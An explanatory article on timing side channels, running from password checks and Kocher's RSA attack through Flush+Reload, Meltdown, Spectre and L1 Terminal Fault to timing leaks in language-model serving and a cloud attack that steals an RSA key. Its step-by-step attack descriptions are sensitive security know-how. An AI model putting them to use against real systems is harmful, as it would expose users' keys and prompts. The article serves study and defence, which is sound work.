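# Timing side channels, from Meltdown and Spectre to machine-learning inference

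## What a timing side channel is, and who can observe a model server

A timing side channel lets an observer infer a secret from how long a computation takes. A simple example is a password check that compares a guess with the stored password one byte at a time and stops at the first byte that differs. The check always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer for each correct byte at the start of the guess. An attacker who can measure these differences precisely can work out the password from them alone.

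A 16-byte secret has 256^16 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and an attacker who learns only whether each guess was right may have to try them all. An attacker who can also time the refusals needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. The attacker tries all 256 values of the first byte and keeps the one with the slowest refusal, because only for that value did the check go on to the second byte, then finds each remaining byte the same way. In practice, the attacker repeats each guess and averages the times, since other activity on the machine and the network blurs any single measurement. *Timing attacks*, an introductory web page from 2022, gives an example with letters. The guess TT takes a little longer to fail than EE or AA, so the password begins with T. TAA then takes longer than THH, so the second letter is A.

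Real products have had this flaw. MITRE's *CWE-1254*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, lists a router whose password check stopped at the first wrong character, which let remote attackers work out the password. Red Hat describes the same pattern in OpenVPN, a program for encrypted network connections. An attacker would try the values 0 to 255 for the first byte of a message's authentication code until one check took slightly longer than the rest. The usual fix is a comparison that always examines every byte.

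*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) brought the idea into cryptography by showing that the running time of a private-key operation can reveal the entire key. Systems such as RSA raise a number y, which the attacker can see, to a secret power x and keep the remainder after division by a public number. Simple code for this goes through x one bit at a time, squaring an intermediate value at every step and also multiplying by y when the bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who already knows the first few bits of x can therefore replay the computation up to that point for each recorded y. The attacker then guesses the next bit, works out how long the next step would have taken under that guess, and subtracts this from the measured total.

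The attacker can tell whether a guess was right from the variance of the times left after subtracting the prediction. Write the total time as T = e + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_w, where t_i is the time spent on bit i and e is measurement error. If the step times are independent, subtracting a correctly predicted step reduces the variance across all recorded messages by Var(t). A wrong prediction subtracts times unrelated to T, which increases the variance by Var(t). Kocher tested this on a 120 MHz Pentium, where the whole operation took about 420 milliseconds and a single multiplication about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds. With 250 timings, the variance test favored the correct step over an incorrect one in about 88% of trials. The attacker can also go back and correct a wrong bit, because later guesses stop reducing the variance after a mistake.

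### Side channels, covert channels and bugs

A side channel is an unintended effect of a computation from which an observer can infer a secret. One such effect is the time the computation takes. *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, also lists power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and sound. An attacker generally needs an instrument on or near the device to measure those three. Any program can measure time, and so can a client across a network, so timing attacks can reach machines that the attacker has never touched.

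A timing side channel also differs from an ordinary software bug, which makes a program do what its specification rules out, such as returning another user's record. A test that compares actual outputs with expected ones can catch such a bug, but the password check above passes every such test. Kocher, Horn and colleagues make the same distinction in *Spectre Attacks* (2018), between software attacks that exploit errors of logic and those that exploit properties of the hardware. The causes of variable timing that Kocher listed in 1996 are mostly optimisations: skipped operations, branches, cached data, and arithmetic instructions whose duration is not fixed. Engineers put them there to save time, and removing them usually makes a program slower.

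In a covert channel, a sender deliberately produces the same sort of effect to pass data to a receiver. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave an early definition while asking how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that none of the data reached the program's owner. In one of his examples, the program varies its mix of computing and input/output, and another process on the same machine reads the resulting changes in system performance as bits. The channel is noisy, but Lampson argued that with a suitable code, any nonzero effect is enough to get the message through, though perhaps very slowly.

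In a side-channel attack, the victim leaks information by accident. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) defines a covert channel as one in which the attacker controls both the sending end and the measuring end. Meltdown and Spectre, the two processor attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, use a covert channel through the CPU cache to carry data out of protected memory.

### CPU caches and how to time them

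A processor can add two numbers in a fraction of a nanosecond, but fetching a number from main memory may take a few hundred times as long. To reduce this delay, processors keep recently used data in CPU caches, which are small, fast memories close to the cores (the units that run programs). If a program reads an address whose contents are already in a cache, the read is a hit and is fast. Otherwise, the read is a miss, and the processor has to fetch the data from main memory, which is slower. It then keeps a copy in the cache, replacing older data.

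Caches hold data in fixed-size blocks called lines, often of 64 bytes, and they come in levels. The Intel Core i5-3470 used in *FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014) has four cores, each with its own 64 KB level 1 cache and 256 KB level 2 cache, and a 6 MB level 3 cache that all four share. The operating system prevents one program from reading another's memory, but it does not prevent one program's reads from changing the contents of a cache they share, which can change the other program's speed.

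Yarom and Falkner's Flush+Reload technique turns this into a precise measurement. It requires memory that attacker and victim can both read. Such memory is common because an operating system normally keeps one copy of a software library in memory for all the programs that use it, and some virtual machine systems also merge identical memory pages. Neither party can alter the shared copy, so sharing it looks harmless. One round of the attack goes as follows.

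1. The attacker picks a line of the shared memory, for example one holding the code of a function that the victim runs only when a key bit is 1, and flushes it from every level of the cache. Intel processors have an instruction for this, which ordinary programs may use.
2. The attacker waits while the victim runs. If the victim uses that line, the processor brings it back into the cache.
3. The attacker reads the line and times the read. A fast read means that the victim used the line during the wait, and a slow one means that it did not.

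On the i5-3470, reads from the level 1 cache took 44 clock cycles, including measurement overhead, and over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290. Yarom and Falkner set the threshold between them at 120 cycles. The gap is only about 200 cycles, or 60 to 70 nanoseconds, but the two groups hardly overlap. The length of the attacker's wait is a compromise, because the victim's access may coincide with the attacker's reload and go unnoticed if the wait is short, while a long wait merges several accesses into one.

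Yarom and Falkner used the technique against GnuPG, an encryption program whose RSA code squared and multiplied much as described above. By watching which functions ran and in what order, they recovered on average 98.7% of the key bits from a single decryption or signature when the spying program and GnuPG ran under one operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines on one host. One run was enough because the attacker sees each step separately, whereas Kocher's method relied on total durations and needed hundreds of them.

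An attacker who shares no memory with the victim can still use Prime+Probe. Each memory address can be cached in only one small group of cache lines, called a set. The attacker fills a set with its own data, waits, and then times how long that data takes to read. If the reads have become slow, someone else's data has displaced the attacker's. Prime+Probe is less precise than Flush+Reload because it identifies only a set, not a particular line, and unrelated activity in the set looks just like the victim's. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version on the level 1 cache, which requires the attacker to run on the same core as the victim. Many processors allow this by letting two threads share a core.

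*PhotoFinish* (Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) shows that making timers coarser, as browsers do to deny attackers a precise clock, achieves little by itself. Its method uses a race between two threads instead of a clock. One thread performs the memory read under test, the other performs a reference read of known speed, and each then writes its own value to the same location. The slower thread writes last, so the final value identifies it. With a calibrated delay added to one side, the race distinguished level 1 cache hits from main-memory reads on all 38 processors tested, and a version inside the Chromium browser also worked in every configuration.

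### How a server answers a prompt

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each identified by a number. To answer a prompt, a server runs a sequence of operations. A few run on its CPU, and those that need the most computation run on a GPU or another accelerator, a chip that performs many multiplications in parallel.

The CPU first tokenises the prompt, cutting the text into tokens and finding each token's number. The model then replaces each number with a vector from the corresponding row of a large table, the embedding table. When people run models on their own machines, this lookup usually stays on the CPU as well, because it takes little compute, while the model's other layers can go to a GPU. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the default in mainstream software for local use.

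The server then generates the answer in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and computes a probability for each possible next token. The server samples the first token of the answer from these probabilities. In decode, the server feeds that token back into the model to get the next one, and repeats this until the model produces an end marker. Prefill can process thousands of tokens in parallel, but decode cannot, because each token depends on the one before it. The CPU looks up the piece of text that matches each new token number (detokenising), and chat services typically stream this text to the user immediately, so the user can start reading before the answer is complete.

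At each decode step, the model relates the newest token to all the earlier ones using two vectors per token in every layer, called the key and the value. To avoid recomputing these vectors for the whole text at every step, the server stores them in the KV cache. This cache works on the same principle as a CPU cache, but it is far larger, and the serving software manages it, normally in the accelerator's memory. Many services keep it after a request ends and reuse it for a later prompt with the same beginning, which is known as prefix caching.

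Anyone who sends a prompt can measure two durations. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first token of the answer. It covers the wait in the server's queue and the prefill, so it grows with the number of prompt tokens the server has to process. Inter-token latency is the time between successive tokens after that, and it reflects the decode phase.

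Both also depend on other users' requests. A single user's decode step would leave most of an accelerator idle, so servers process many requests in one batch. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, reviewed the code and documentation of the mainstream serving engines, the programs that do this scheduling, and found that they all work in steps. The engine selects a batch, runs the model once over it, releases the resulting tokens, then repeats. A request in decode adds one token to the step, while a request in prefill adds as much of its prompt as still fits. On an Nvidia L40S, the GPU that Sun and Xiao mainly used, the open-source engine vLLM by default admits up to 2,048 tokens per step, first come, first served. Lengthening or shortening the work at the front of the queue therefore delays or speeds up everything behind it.

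### Three observers

In *Beyond Data Privacy*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) sort side-channel attacks on chatbots by what leaks: the time the model takes to generate text, the prompt cache, or the size and timing of network packets. Sorting them by the observer's position is more useful for judging defences, because it shows what an attacker needs before starting. It also includes attacks on the processor's own cache, which their scheme leaves out.

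The closest observer is code running on the same machine as the model. On a personal computer, this might be a harmless-looking application or editor plug-in; on a rented server, it might be another customer's virtual machine on the same physical host. The main difficulty is getting the code onto the machine, where it needs no administrator rights. It times its own memory reads, which differ by tens of nanoseconds. In the attack by Gao and colleagues, the spy program opens the model file read-only, so it shares the embedding table with the victim. A cache hit on row j then means that token j has just gone through the model. In the attack by Weiss and colleagues, the spy program shares only the code of the tokeniser library with the victim, which operating systems allow by default. It uses Flush+Reload on that code to learn when the victim is detokenising, and therefore when to run Prime+Probe.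 A GPU does not protect the victim in either case, because the table lookups happen on the CPU.

Another customer of the same service, known as a tenant, needs only an account. This observer cannot run code on the server or see anyone else's traffic, but can send prompts and time each token of the answers. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, Sun and Xiao compared a request whose first 1,024 tokens were already in the prompt cache with one whose tokens were not. With the cached request, all 16 requests waiting behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, a difference about a million times the gap between a CPU cache hit and a miss. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found that the delays between a customer's own tokens tracked how full the shared server's KV cache was. The relation was stable enough to serve as a probe when four or more requests ran at once. An attacker can use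 it to learn about the server's load, but not about anyone's text.

The third position is on the network between a user and the service. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, mention a malicious internet provider, a compromised router, and a device on the same wireless network. Encryption hides the content from all of them, but not the timing or size of each packet. Since the server streams its answer token by token, the gaps between packets follow the gaps between tokens. These gaps would reveal little if every token took equally long, but many services speed up generation with methods that do less work on predictable text. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so easy passages come out in quick bursts and hard ones slowly. An observer on the network can watch other people's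 conversations without taking part, whereas a fellow customer has to send its own queries. Carlini and Nasr also consider a stronger attacker who controls part of the prompt, such as a company whose application wraps the user's words in a template, and who sees only how long the reply takes.

Network noise used to give servers fair protection against remote timing attacks. Suppose the delay between client and server varies with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. Averaging N measurements divides that noise by √N, so reducing it to the size of a timing difference d takes about (1 ms / d)² measurements. Detecting a 70-nanosecond CPU cache miss would therefore take about 200 million measurements, while one is enough for a 68-millisecond shift.

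Carlini and Nasr make the same argument. They note that the timing differences in classical attacks are on the order of microseconds, while a large model often spends a fraction of a second on a single token, so anything that changes the amount of work per token can be detected from far away. A streamed answer also gives a new measurement with every token. Their tests requested 150 tokens at a time, so one reply gave a long series of gaps, whereas a password check gives a single measurement. Sun and Xiao calculate that their attack tolerates errors of up to about 38 milliseconds in the attacker's timestamps.

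A shared server, however, adds noise unrelated to the network. Other customers' requests take up room in the same steps, and their effects are as large as the signal. The attack by Sun and Xiao works reliably only if no other request enters the server during a window of at least 22 milliseconds. If requests arrive at random, the chance that none does is above 80% only when the server receives fewer than about ten other requests a second.

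## How Meltdown and Spectre read memory

Flush+Reload alone shows an attacker which lines of shared memory a victim has used, but Meltdown and Spectre reveal the contents of memory that the attacker has no permission to read. Both make the processor run a few instructions that a correct run of the program would never include. These instructions load a cache line whose position depends on a secret byte. The processor soon discards their results, but the line stays in the cache, where the attacker can find it by timing memory reads.

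### Running ahead and rolling back

A program must behave as if the processor carried out its instructions one at a time, in order. Internally, fast processors use out-of-order execution, because otherwise a single slow read from memory would delay every instruction after it. The processor starts an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready and a suitable part of the core is free, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. It keeps the results in a buffer and makes them final strictly in program order, a step known as retirement. If an instruction causes an error, such as a division by zero, the processor raises an exception when that instruction retires. Later instructions may already have run by then, and the processor discards their results.

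At a branch, such as an "if" statement, the processor may not know which instructions come next. If the condition depends on a value in main memory, finding out can take several hundred clock cycles. The processor therefore predicts the outcome from a record of recent branches and continues along the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was right, the processor keeps the results and has saved the wait. If it was wrong, the processor restores its registers (the small stores that hold the values it is working on) to their state at the branch and takes the other path. On an i7-4650U, a laptop processor, Kocher and colleagues found that memory reads still happened with up to 188 simple instructions between them and the mispredicted branch.

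Instructions that run but lose their results in this way are called transient instructions. Discarding their results restores the registers and memory contents that a program can read directly, but not the caches. A cache line loaded by a transient instruction stays in place and changes how long the next read of that address takes. The industry had assumed that leaving the line there was safe, because it is still a correct copy of main memory and cannot make any program compute a wrong answer.

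### Meltdown

Each program uses its own set of virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses, the locations in memory, using page tables. These tables have an entry for each page of memory, usually 4 KB. Each entry includes permission bits, one of which can restrict the page to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Before Meltdown, operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's page tables to make switching between program and kernel fast, and relied on this bit to protect it. Linux and OS X even mapped the machine's entire physical memory there, so only this bit kept a program from reading everything in memory, including other programs' data.

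When a program reads a kernel address, the processor raises an exception only when the read retires. On vulnerable processors, later instructions may have received the data by then.

Lipp and colleagues introduced the leak with a harmless example. Their program raised an exception and then, in a line of code that should never run, read from one page of a 256-page array, chosen by a variable set to 84. They had flushed the array from the cache beforehand, and afterwards they timed a read from every page. Only the read from page 84 was fast, which showed that the line had run. They used whole pages because processors often load neighbouring cache lines in advance, which would cause false hits, but not across a page boundary.

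The full attack takes the page number from a secret byte instead of a known variable.

1. The attacker flushes the 256-page array from the cache, then reads a byte at a kernel address. Suppose that the byte is 84.
2. Before the exception arrives, the next instructions multiply the byte by 4,096 and read from that position in the array, which is the start of page 84. This brings one line of page 84 into the cache.
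3. The forbidden read reaches retirement. The processor raises the exception and discards the byte, along with everything computed from it.
4. The attacker, whose program has survived the exception, times a read from each of the 256 pages. The fast one is page 84, so the secret byte was 84.

Step 2 is a race against the exception. If the attacker loses, the processor has already replaced the byte with zero. The code by Lipp and colleagues therefore retried whenever it read a zero, and concluded that a byte really was zero only if no page became fast to access.

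On an Intel Core i7-6700K, the attack read kernel memory at up to 503 KB/s, with 0.02% of bytes wrong. It used TSX, an Intel feature that runs a group of instructions as a unit and undoes them all if one fails, so no exception reached the operating system. Without TSX, the program had to catch an exception on each read, and the rate fell to 123 KB/s. Timing 256 pages for every byte would have taken nearly all of the running time, so both tests extracted one bit at a time, which requires only one timed read. At 503 KB/s, copying 8 GB of memory takes about four and a half hours.

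An attacker can find the kernel even when Linux places it at a random address each time the machine starts. On a machine with 8 GB of memory, this takes at most 128 attempts. Lipp and colleagues recovered passwords saved in Firefox. They also read data across containers, which are isolated environments that share one kernel. Some cheaper hosting companies use containers to separate customers.

They reproduced Meltdown on nine Intel processors, two of them in rented cloud machines, and described Intel designs going back to 2010 as affected. On AMD and ARM processors, the example with 84 worked but the full attack did not. At the time, they could not rule out that their code was too slow to win the race. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) gives a better explanation for AMD. AMD's processors pass a dummy value to the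 later instructions in place of the forbidden data, so winning the race gains the attacker nothing. Kocher and colleagues later listed a few ARM processors as vulnerable.

### Spectre variant 1: getting past a bounds check

Spectre does not need a forbidden read at all. Its first variant works on ordinary, correct code such as this, which Kocher and colleagues use as their example:

```
if (x < array1_size)
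    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
```

The number x comes from outside, for instance from a program calling the kernel. The first line is a bounds check, which tests whether x is a valid position in array1. The second line reads the byte at that position and uses it to choose a page of array2. Suppose array1 holds 16 bytes starting at address 1,000, and the victim keeps a secret byte at address 5,000. If an attacker supplies x = 4,000, the second line would read the secret byte, which the bounds check is meant to prevent.

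1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of x, so that the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. The attacker gets array1_size and array2 out of the cache. The secret itself should be in the cache, which it will be if the victim has used it recently.
3. The attacker calls the code with x = 4,000. The processor has to fetch array1_size from main memory, predicts that the check will pass, and goes ahead. It reads the secret at address 5,000, which arrives quickly, and starts loading the matching page of array2.
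4. The value of array1_size arrives. Since 4,000 is not less than 16, the processor restores its registers, but the line from array2 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times reads from the 256 pages of array2 and takes the fast one as the value of the byte.

If the attacker cannot read array2, they can use Prime+Probe instead of the last step. They can also call the function again with a valid x and time the whole call, which tends to be faster if array1[x] equals the secret byte. By trying different values of x, the attacker can find the secret without sharing memory with the victim.

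An unoptimised C version of Spectre read about 10 KB/s on the i7-4650U, with an error rate below 0.01%. This is a fiftieth of Meltdown's best rate, but fast enough to read an encryption key almost instantly. But the attacking and victim functions were in the same demonstration program, so the figure measures only the mechanism, not the work of finding suitable code in other software.

A web browser removes that difficulty because it runs code that websites supply. Browsers compile JavaScript into machine code and add bounds checks to confine each script to its own data. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script for Chrome 62 that got past such a check and read private memory from the browser process it was running in. JavaScript has no instruction for flushing the cache, so the script pushed data out by reading about 2,000 other addresses. Chrome had deliberately made its clock imprecise, so the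 script used a second thread counting down in shared memory as its clock. In another test, they read kernel memory through eBPF, a Linux feature that let ordinary users submit small programs for the kernel to check and run.

Attackers who cannot supply their own code need a gadget, a piece of the victim's code that leaks a secret when it runs speculatively, and these are harder to find. Canella and colleagues examined the places that developers had protected against variant 1 in version 5.0 of the Linux kernel. They classed 172 as single array reads, which load a secret into the cache but do not reveal it without a second gadget. Another 127 also used the value in a comparison, which might leak one bit. They found no double array reads like the one in the example above, but in 16 places the value read became the address of the next function to run, which is more dangerous. At that time, only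 five academic papers had described attacks that exploited Spectre gadgets in real software, most often in code that the victim had compiled for the attacker, as happens in a browser.

### Spectre variant 2: misdirecting a branch

An "if" statement has two possible continuations, so in variant 1 the attacker can only make the processor take the wrong one. An indirect branch, which takes its destination from a register or from memory, can go anywhere. Programs use indirect branches, for example, to call one of several functions depending on an object's type. If the destination is slow to arrive, the processor predicts it using the branch target buffer, a table of recent branches and their destinations.

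On the processors that Kocher and colleagues tested, the predictions did not depend on which program had done the earlier branching, so an attacker could train the predictor from a separate program. The attacking program repeatedly jumps to a virtual address, imitating the sequence of jumps that leads up to the victim's indirect branch. When the victim reaches that branch, the processor speculatively jumps to the same virtual address in the victim's memory and runs the code there until the true destination is known. The attacking program needs no code of its own at that address if it catches the resulting exception. Training worked between two threads sharing a core, but Kocher and colleagues saw no effect from one core to another.

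The attacker picks an address where the victim has a gadget. If the attacker controls the values in two registers, the gadget needs only two instructions. One reads memory at the address in the first register and adds the result to the second register, and the other reads memory at the resulting address. The attacker can then use the first register to choose which secret to read and the second to control where its trace appears in the cache. The gadget must be in memory that the victim can execute, which in most programs includes several megabytes of shared system libraries. Kocher and colleagues found a gadget in a standard Windows library and used it to read the memory of a test program that hashed a secret key together with the contents of a file. The program had no vulnerable bounds check.

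Turner's *Retpoline*, which describes Google's repair for variant 2, points out that the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the victim's code and its location in memory. This is a real obstacle to attacking most programs, but operating system kernels are easier targets because large parts of their code are the same on many machines.

### Where the two attacks differ

Canella and colleagues classify transient-execution attacks by what triggers the transient instructions. The trigger in Meltdown is an instruction that causes a fault (an exception the processor can recover from) but still passes data to the instructions after it, while in Spectre it is a wrong prediction. Most of the other differences between the two attacks follow from this one.

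| | Meltdown | Spectre variants 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary that fails | Permission bit enforced by the processor | Rule in software, such as a bounds check or the intended target of a call |
| Code that runs transiently | The attacker's own program | Code inside the victim's process |
| Processors affected | Many from Intel, a few from ARM | Intel, AMD, ARM, IBM and most other fast designs |
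| Effect of separate kernel page tables | Stops it | None |

The second row can be confusing in the browser case because the attacker wrote the script. The script runs inside the browser's process, so its transient code has that process's permissions, and the processor lets the process read all of its own memory. Only the bounds check that the browser added was supposed to stop the script from reading outside its bounds. In Meltdown, the processor itself is supposed to refuse the read.

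This also explains the last row. If a program's page tables have no entry for the kernel's memory, a kernel address does not translate to any physical location, so the processor has nothing to fetch and pass on. Separate page tables cannot stop Spectre this way, because the victim makes the read and needs access to its own secrets to do its work. When an attacker leads the kernel past a bounds check, the kernel is using its own page tables, which map everything. The browser attack does not involve the kernel's memory.

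The names Meltdown and Spectre have caused some confusion. Lipp and colleagues note that a Meltdown attacker can place the forbidden read behind a mispredicted branch, so that the processor never raises the exception. This is still Meltdown, because the data comes from a read that the processor should have refused. Canella and colleagues reclassify as Meltdown an attack that its discoverers had called Spectre variant 1.2. That attack transiently overwrites read-only memory, so it too bypasses a permission bit.

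They also tested bound, an x86 instruction that checks an array index in hardware and raises an exception if the index is out of range. The attack looks like Spectre variant 1 because an out-of-range read gets past a bounds check, but they class it as a Meltdown-type attack because it involves no prediction. It worked on both Intel and AMD processors, so AMD's resistance to the original Meltdown did not extend to every attack of the same type.

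### L1 Terminal Fault

Intel disclosed another flaw, L1 Terminal Fault, in August 2018. It is a good test of the distinction because it resembles Meltdown in most respects but bypasses the main fix for Meltdown.

Every page table entry has a "present" bit. The operating system clears it when the page is no longer in memory, for example after moving the page to disk, and a program that then reads the page causes a fault. Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* (2018) explains that, before the fault takes effect, the processor abandons the translation but still forms a physical address from whatever the entry contains. If data from that address is in the level 1 cache, the processor may pass it to the following instructions, which can leave a trace of it just as in Meltdown. In Intel's example, an entry for the page at physical address 0x1000 reads 0x1001, where the final 1 is the present bit. Clearing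 the bit leaves 0x1000, so the entry is marked as not present but still contains the page's address.

L1 Terminal Fault is a Meltdown-type attack under the criteria of Canella and colleagues because a fault triggers it, the attacker's own code runs transiently, and it breaks a boundary that the processor enforces. The hardware fix also supports this classification. Newer Intel processors withhold data from faulting reads, which blocks Meltdown, and Intel lists the same processors as immune to L1 Terminal Fault.

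However, separate kernel page tables do not stop L1 Terminal Fault, as Cyberus Technology, whose researchers helped to discover Meltdown, warns in its notice *L1 Terminal Fault Vulnerability*. This defence relies on an attacker being unable to reach memory that has no valid page-table entry, but L1 Terminal Fault works with an invalid entry. Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Foreshadow-NG* that removing secrets from a program's address space is now necessary but no longer sufficient. The last row of the table therefore describes the original Meltdown and can't be used to decide whether another attack is of the same type.

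The attack works only if the secret is in the level 1 cache of the physical core that the attacker is using, and data does not stay there long. An ordinary program also cannot edit page tables, so it has to wait for the operating system to leave an entry containing a useful address. Weisse and colleagues confirmed on an i7-6820HQ that such entries leak cached data. An attacker in a virtual machine is in a much stronger position because the virtual machine's operating system writes its own page tables. Normally, the processor translates the addresses in those tables a second time to keep each virtual machine within its own share of memory. During a terminal fault it skips that step, so the attacker can specify any physical address on the host.

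Operating systems protect themselves by changing the unused bits. In Intel's example, the operating system clears the present bit and sets high-order bits so that the entry refers to an address far beyond any installed memory. This does not help against a hostile virtual machine, which can write any entry. The host must instead empty the level 1 cache before letting the virtual machine run, and keep secrets off the other thread of the same core while the virtual machine is running.

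### The first repairs

Canella and colleagues divide a transient-execution attack into five phases. The attacker prepares the caches and predictors, a trigger instruction starts the transient execution, the transient instructions encode the secret, the processor discards their results, and the attacker recovers the secret from the traces that remain. The attacker uses timing only in the last phase, to extract data that the processor has already read and should have protected.

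Fixes that target timing have therefore been the least effective. Chrome's imprecise clock, for example, did not stop the script described above. Two proposed hardware designs, SafeSpec and InvisiSpec, would keep speculatively loaded data out of the normal caches until the processor has confirmed its prediction. This would stop these attacks from using the cache but would leave other channels open. Kocher and colleagues give the example of a transient multiplication that occupies the core's multiplier for a time that depends on the numbers being multiplied. A later multiplication has to wait, and the length of the wait leaks information even if the cache never changes.

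The repairs that the industry deployed in 2018 mostly act earlier, on the transient instructions or on what they can read.

**Kernel page-table isolation** gives each program two sets of page tables. The processor uses the full set while the kernel runs and a reduced set while the program runs. The reduced set leaves out the kernel's memory, except for a few kilobytes that x86 processors need to enter the kernel. The idea came from KAISER, a patch researchers had designed to hide the kernel's location. Lipp and colleagues tested the patch on Linux and found that Meltdown could no longer read kernel memory. The kernel memory that remains mapped holds no passwords or keys, but it may hold addresses that reveal where the rest of the kernel is. Switching between the two sets also slows nearly every call to the kernel.

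**Speculation barriers** address variant 1. On x86 processors, the LFENCE instruction delays later instructions until earlier ones have finished. In the example above, a barrier between the bounds check and the array read stops the processor from reading the secret before it knows that the check has failed. For arrays, a method that slows the program less is to force the index into range with a bit mask, so that even a speculative read stays in or close to the array. Neither method helps against Meltdown, because attackers would not add them to their own programs.

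Programmers have to decide where the barriers go. Putting one on both sides of every branch would be safe but would effectively switch off branch prediction. Microsoft's C compiler added barriers only where it recognised a known dangerous pattern, so it missed many other vulnerable patterns. In April 2018, an automatic search of the Linux kernel reported 736 possible gadgets, many of them false alarms, when developers had protected about 15 places. The Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* page still describes the protection as case by case, with no guarantee that it covers every possible attack.

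Retpoline blocks Spectre variant 2 by replacing each indirect branch with a return, the instruction that ends a function and goes back to its caller. Processors predict returns from a separate list of recent calls, the return stack buffer, so the program can set the prediction itself.

1. The program makes a call. This records the same return address in two places: the processor's return stack buffer and the program's own stack in memory. At that address is a harmless endless loop.
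2. The program overwrites the copy in memory with the real destination.
3. The program executes a return. The processor predicts from its buffer and speculatively runs the endless loop, where it can leak nothing. When the real address arrives from memory, it abandons the loop and goes to the correct destination.

When a retpoline replaces an indirect branch, the processor does not use whatever the attacker has put in the branch target buffer. Variant 2 needs five elements, according to Intel's *Retpoline*, so removing one is enough to stop it. However, the processor can no longer usefully predict these branches. Turner found that a retpoline runs within a few cycles of an ordinary indirect branch with prediction switched off, and suggests checking first for the most likely destination and jumping there directly.

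Retpoline can fail when the return stack buffer runs empty, because Intel processors from the Skylake generation (2015) onwards then fall back on the branch target buffer, which the attacker may have trained. To prevent this, operating systems refill the return stack buffer at certain moments, and Intel changed the behaviour of some processors by updating their internal code. Retpoline also doesn't protect against variant 1, because it doesn't change ordinary "if" statements.

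On newer x86 processors, Linux instead uses Enhanced IBRS, a faster hardware feature that separates the kernel's branch predictions from those of ordinary programs. But according to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel and ordinary programs still share the history of recent branches, which helps to select the prediction. Researchers have used this shared history to steer the kernel's speculation again. Preventing this attack requires either another processor setting or a routine that clears the history.

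## Transient-execution attacks on cloud hosts that serve models

Cloud providers often run virtual machines rented by unrelated customers on the same physical computer. The 2018 fixes are meant to keep these customers isolated from each other. But many of them block only particular ways of exploiting a flaw, because removing the flaw itself in software would slow the machine too much. In 2025, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested whether the fixes were enough to isolate customers on Google's and Amazon's production clouds.

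### L1TF Reloaded

*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes an attack that revives L1 Terminal Fault, the 2018 flaw that lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the level 1 cache of its core. Google and Amazon gave permission for the tests and knew in advance when and where they would run. The researchers rented virtual machines through the ordinary customer interface and received no inside information. To avoid exposing real customers' data, they attacked their own virtual machines on dedicated hosts, which a provider reserves for a single customer. Both companies confirmed that these hosts have the same hardware and software as shared ones.

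The hosts had Intel Skylake processors, which need software protection against L1 Terminal Fault. The researchers timed operations inside their own virtual machine to work out which protections were active. The hosts emptied the level 1 cache before resuming a virtual machine, unless only vetted kernel code had run in the meantime. They also appeared to use core scheduling, which keeps mutually untrusted virtual machines from running on the two threads of one core at the same time. Together, these measures stop one virtual machine from directly reading another's data.

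However, they leave a gap in which the hypervisor, the host software that manages the virtual machines, can run on one thread of a core while a customer's virtual machine runs on the other. Linux developers knew this but doubted that anyone could exploit it in practice. The gap is short, and the hypervisor normally handles little that an attacker would want during that time.

L1TF Reloaded makes the hypervisor load more valuable data by using a half-Spectre gadget, which has only a single array read and loads a secret into the cache without revealing it. The Amsterdam group found one in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

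1. On one thread, the attacker's virtual machine sends the hypervisor requests that carry out the first steps of Spectre variant 1. The hypervisor speculatively reads from an address the attacker has chosen, which brings the data into the level 1 cache.
2. On the other thread of the same core, the attacker uses L1 Terminal Fault to read the data before the hypervisor empties the cache.

Core scheduling helps the attacker here, because it places the virtual machine's two virtual processors on the same core at the same time.

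On Google's hosts, the hypervisor mapped all of the machine's physical memory, so the attack could reach any byte. The attack read about one byte per second. Around 95% of the bytes were correct on Amazon's hosts and on standard Linux, but only about half were correct on Google's, because of a defence that Google has not made public.

An attacker this slow can't search hundreds of gigabytes, so the program followed pointers through the kernel's records, from the list of running processes to the victim's virtual machine and then to the memory of its web server. A single wrong byte would have sent it to the wrong place, so it checked its position every few steps. In a list whose entries point both forwards and backwards, for example, it confirmed that each entry pointed back to the one before it. Its target was the server's private RSA key, which consists of two large prime numbers. An error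 in reading either one would almost certainly produce a number that is not prime, so the attacker could check the stolen key by testing whether both numbers were prime.

On Google's cloud, 25 of 28 runs recovered the whole key, taking 14.2 hours on average. Finding the gadget's physical location took 10.9 of those hours, though this varied from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took less than half an hour. The researchers then added virtual machines that put load on the caches, disks and network, and all ten further runs succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average. Activity from other customers therefore gives little protection against this attack.

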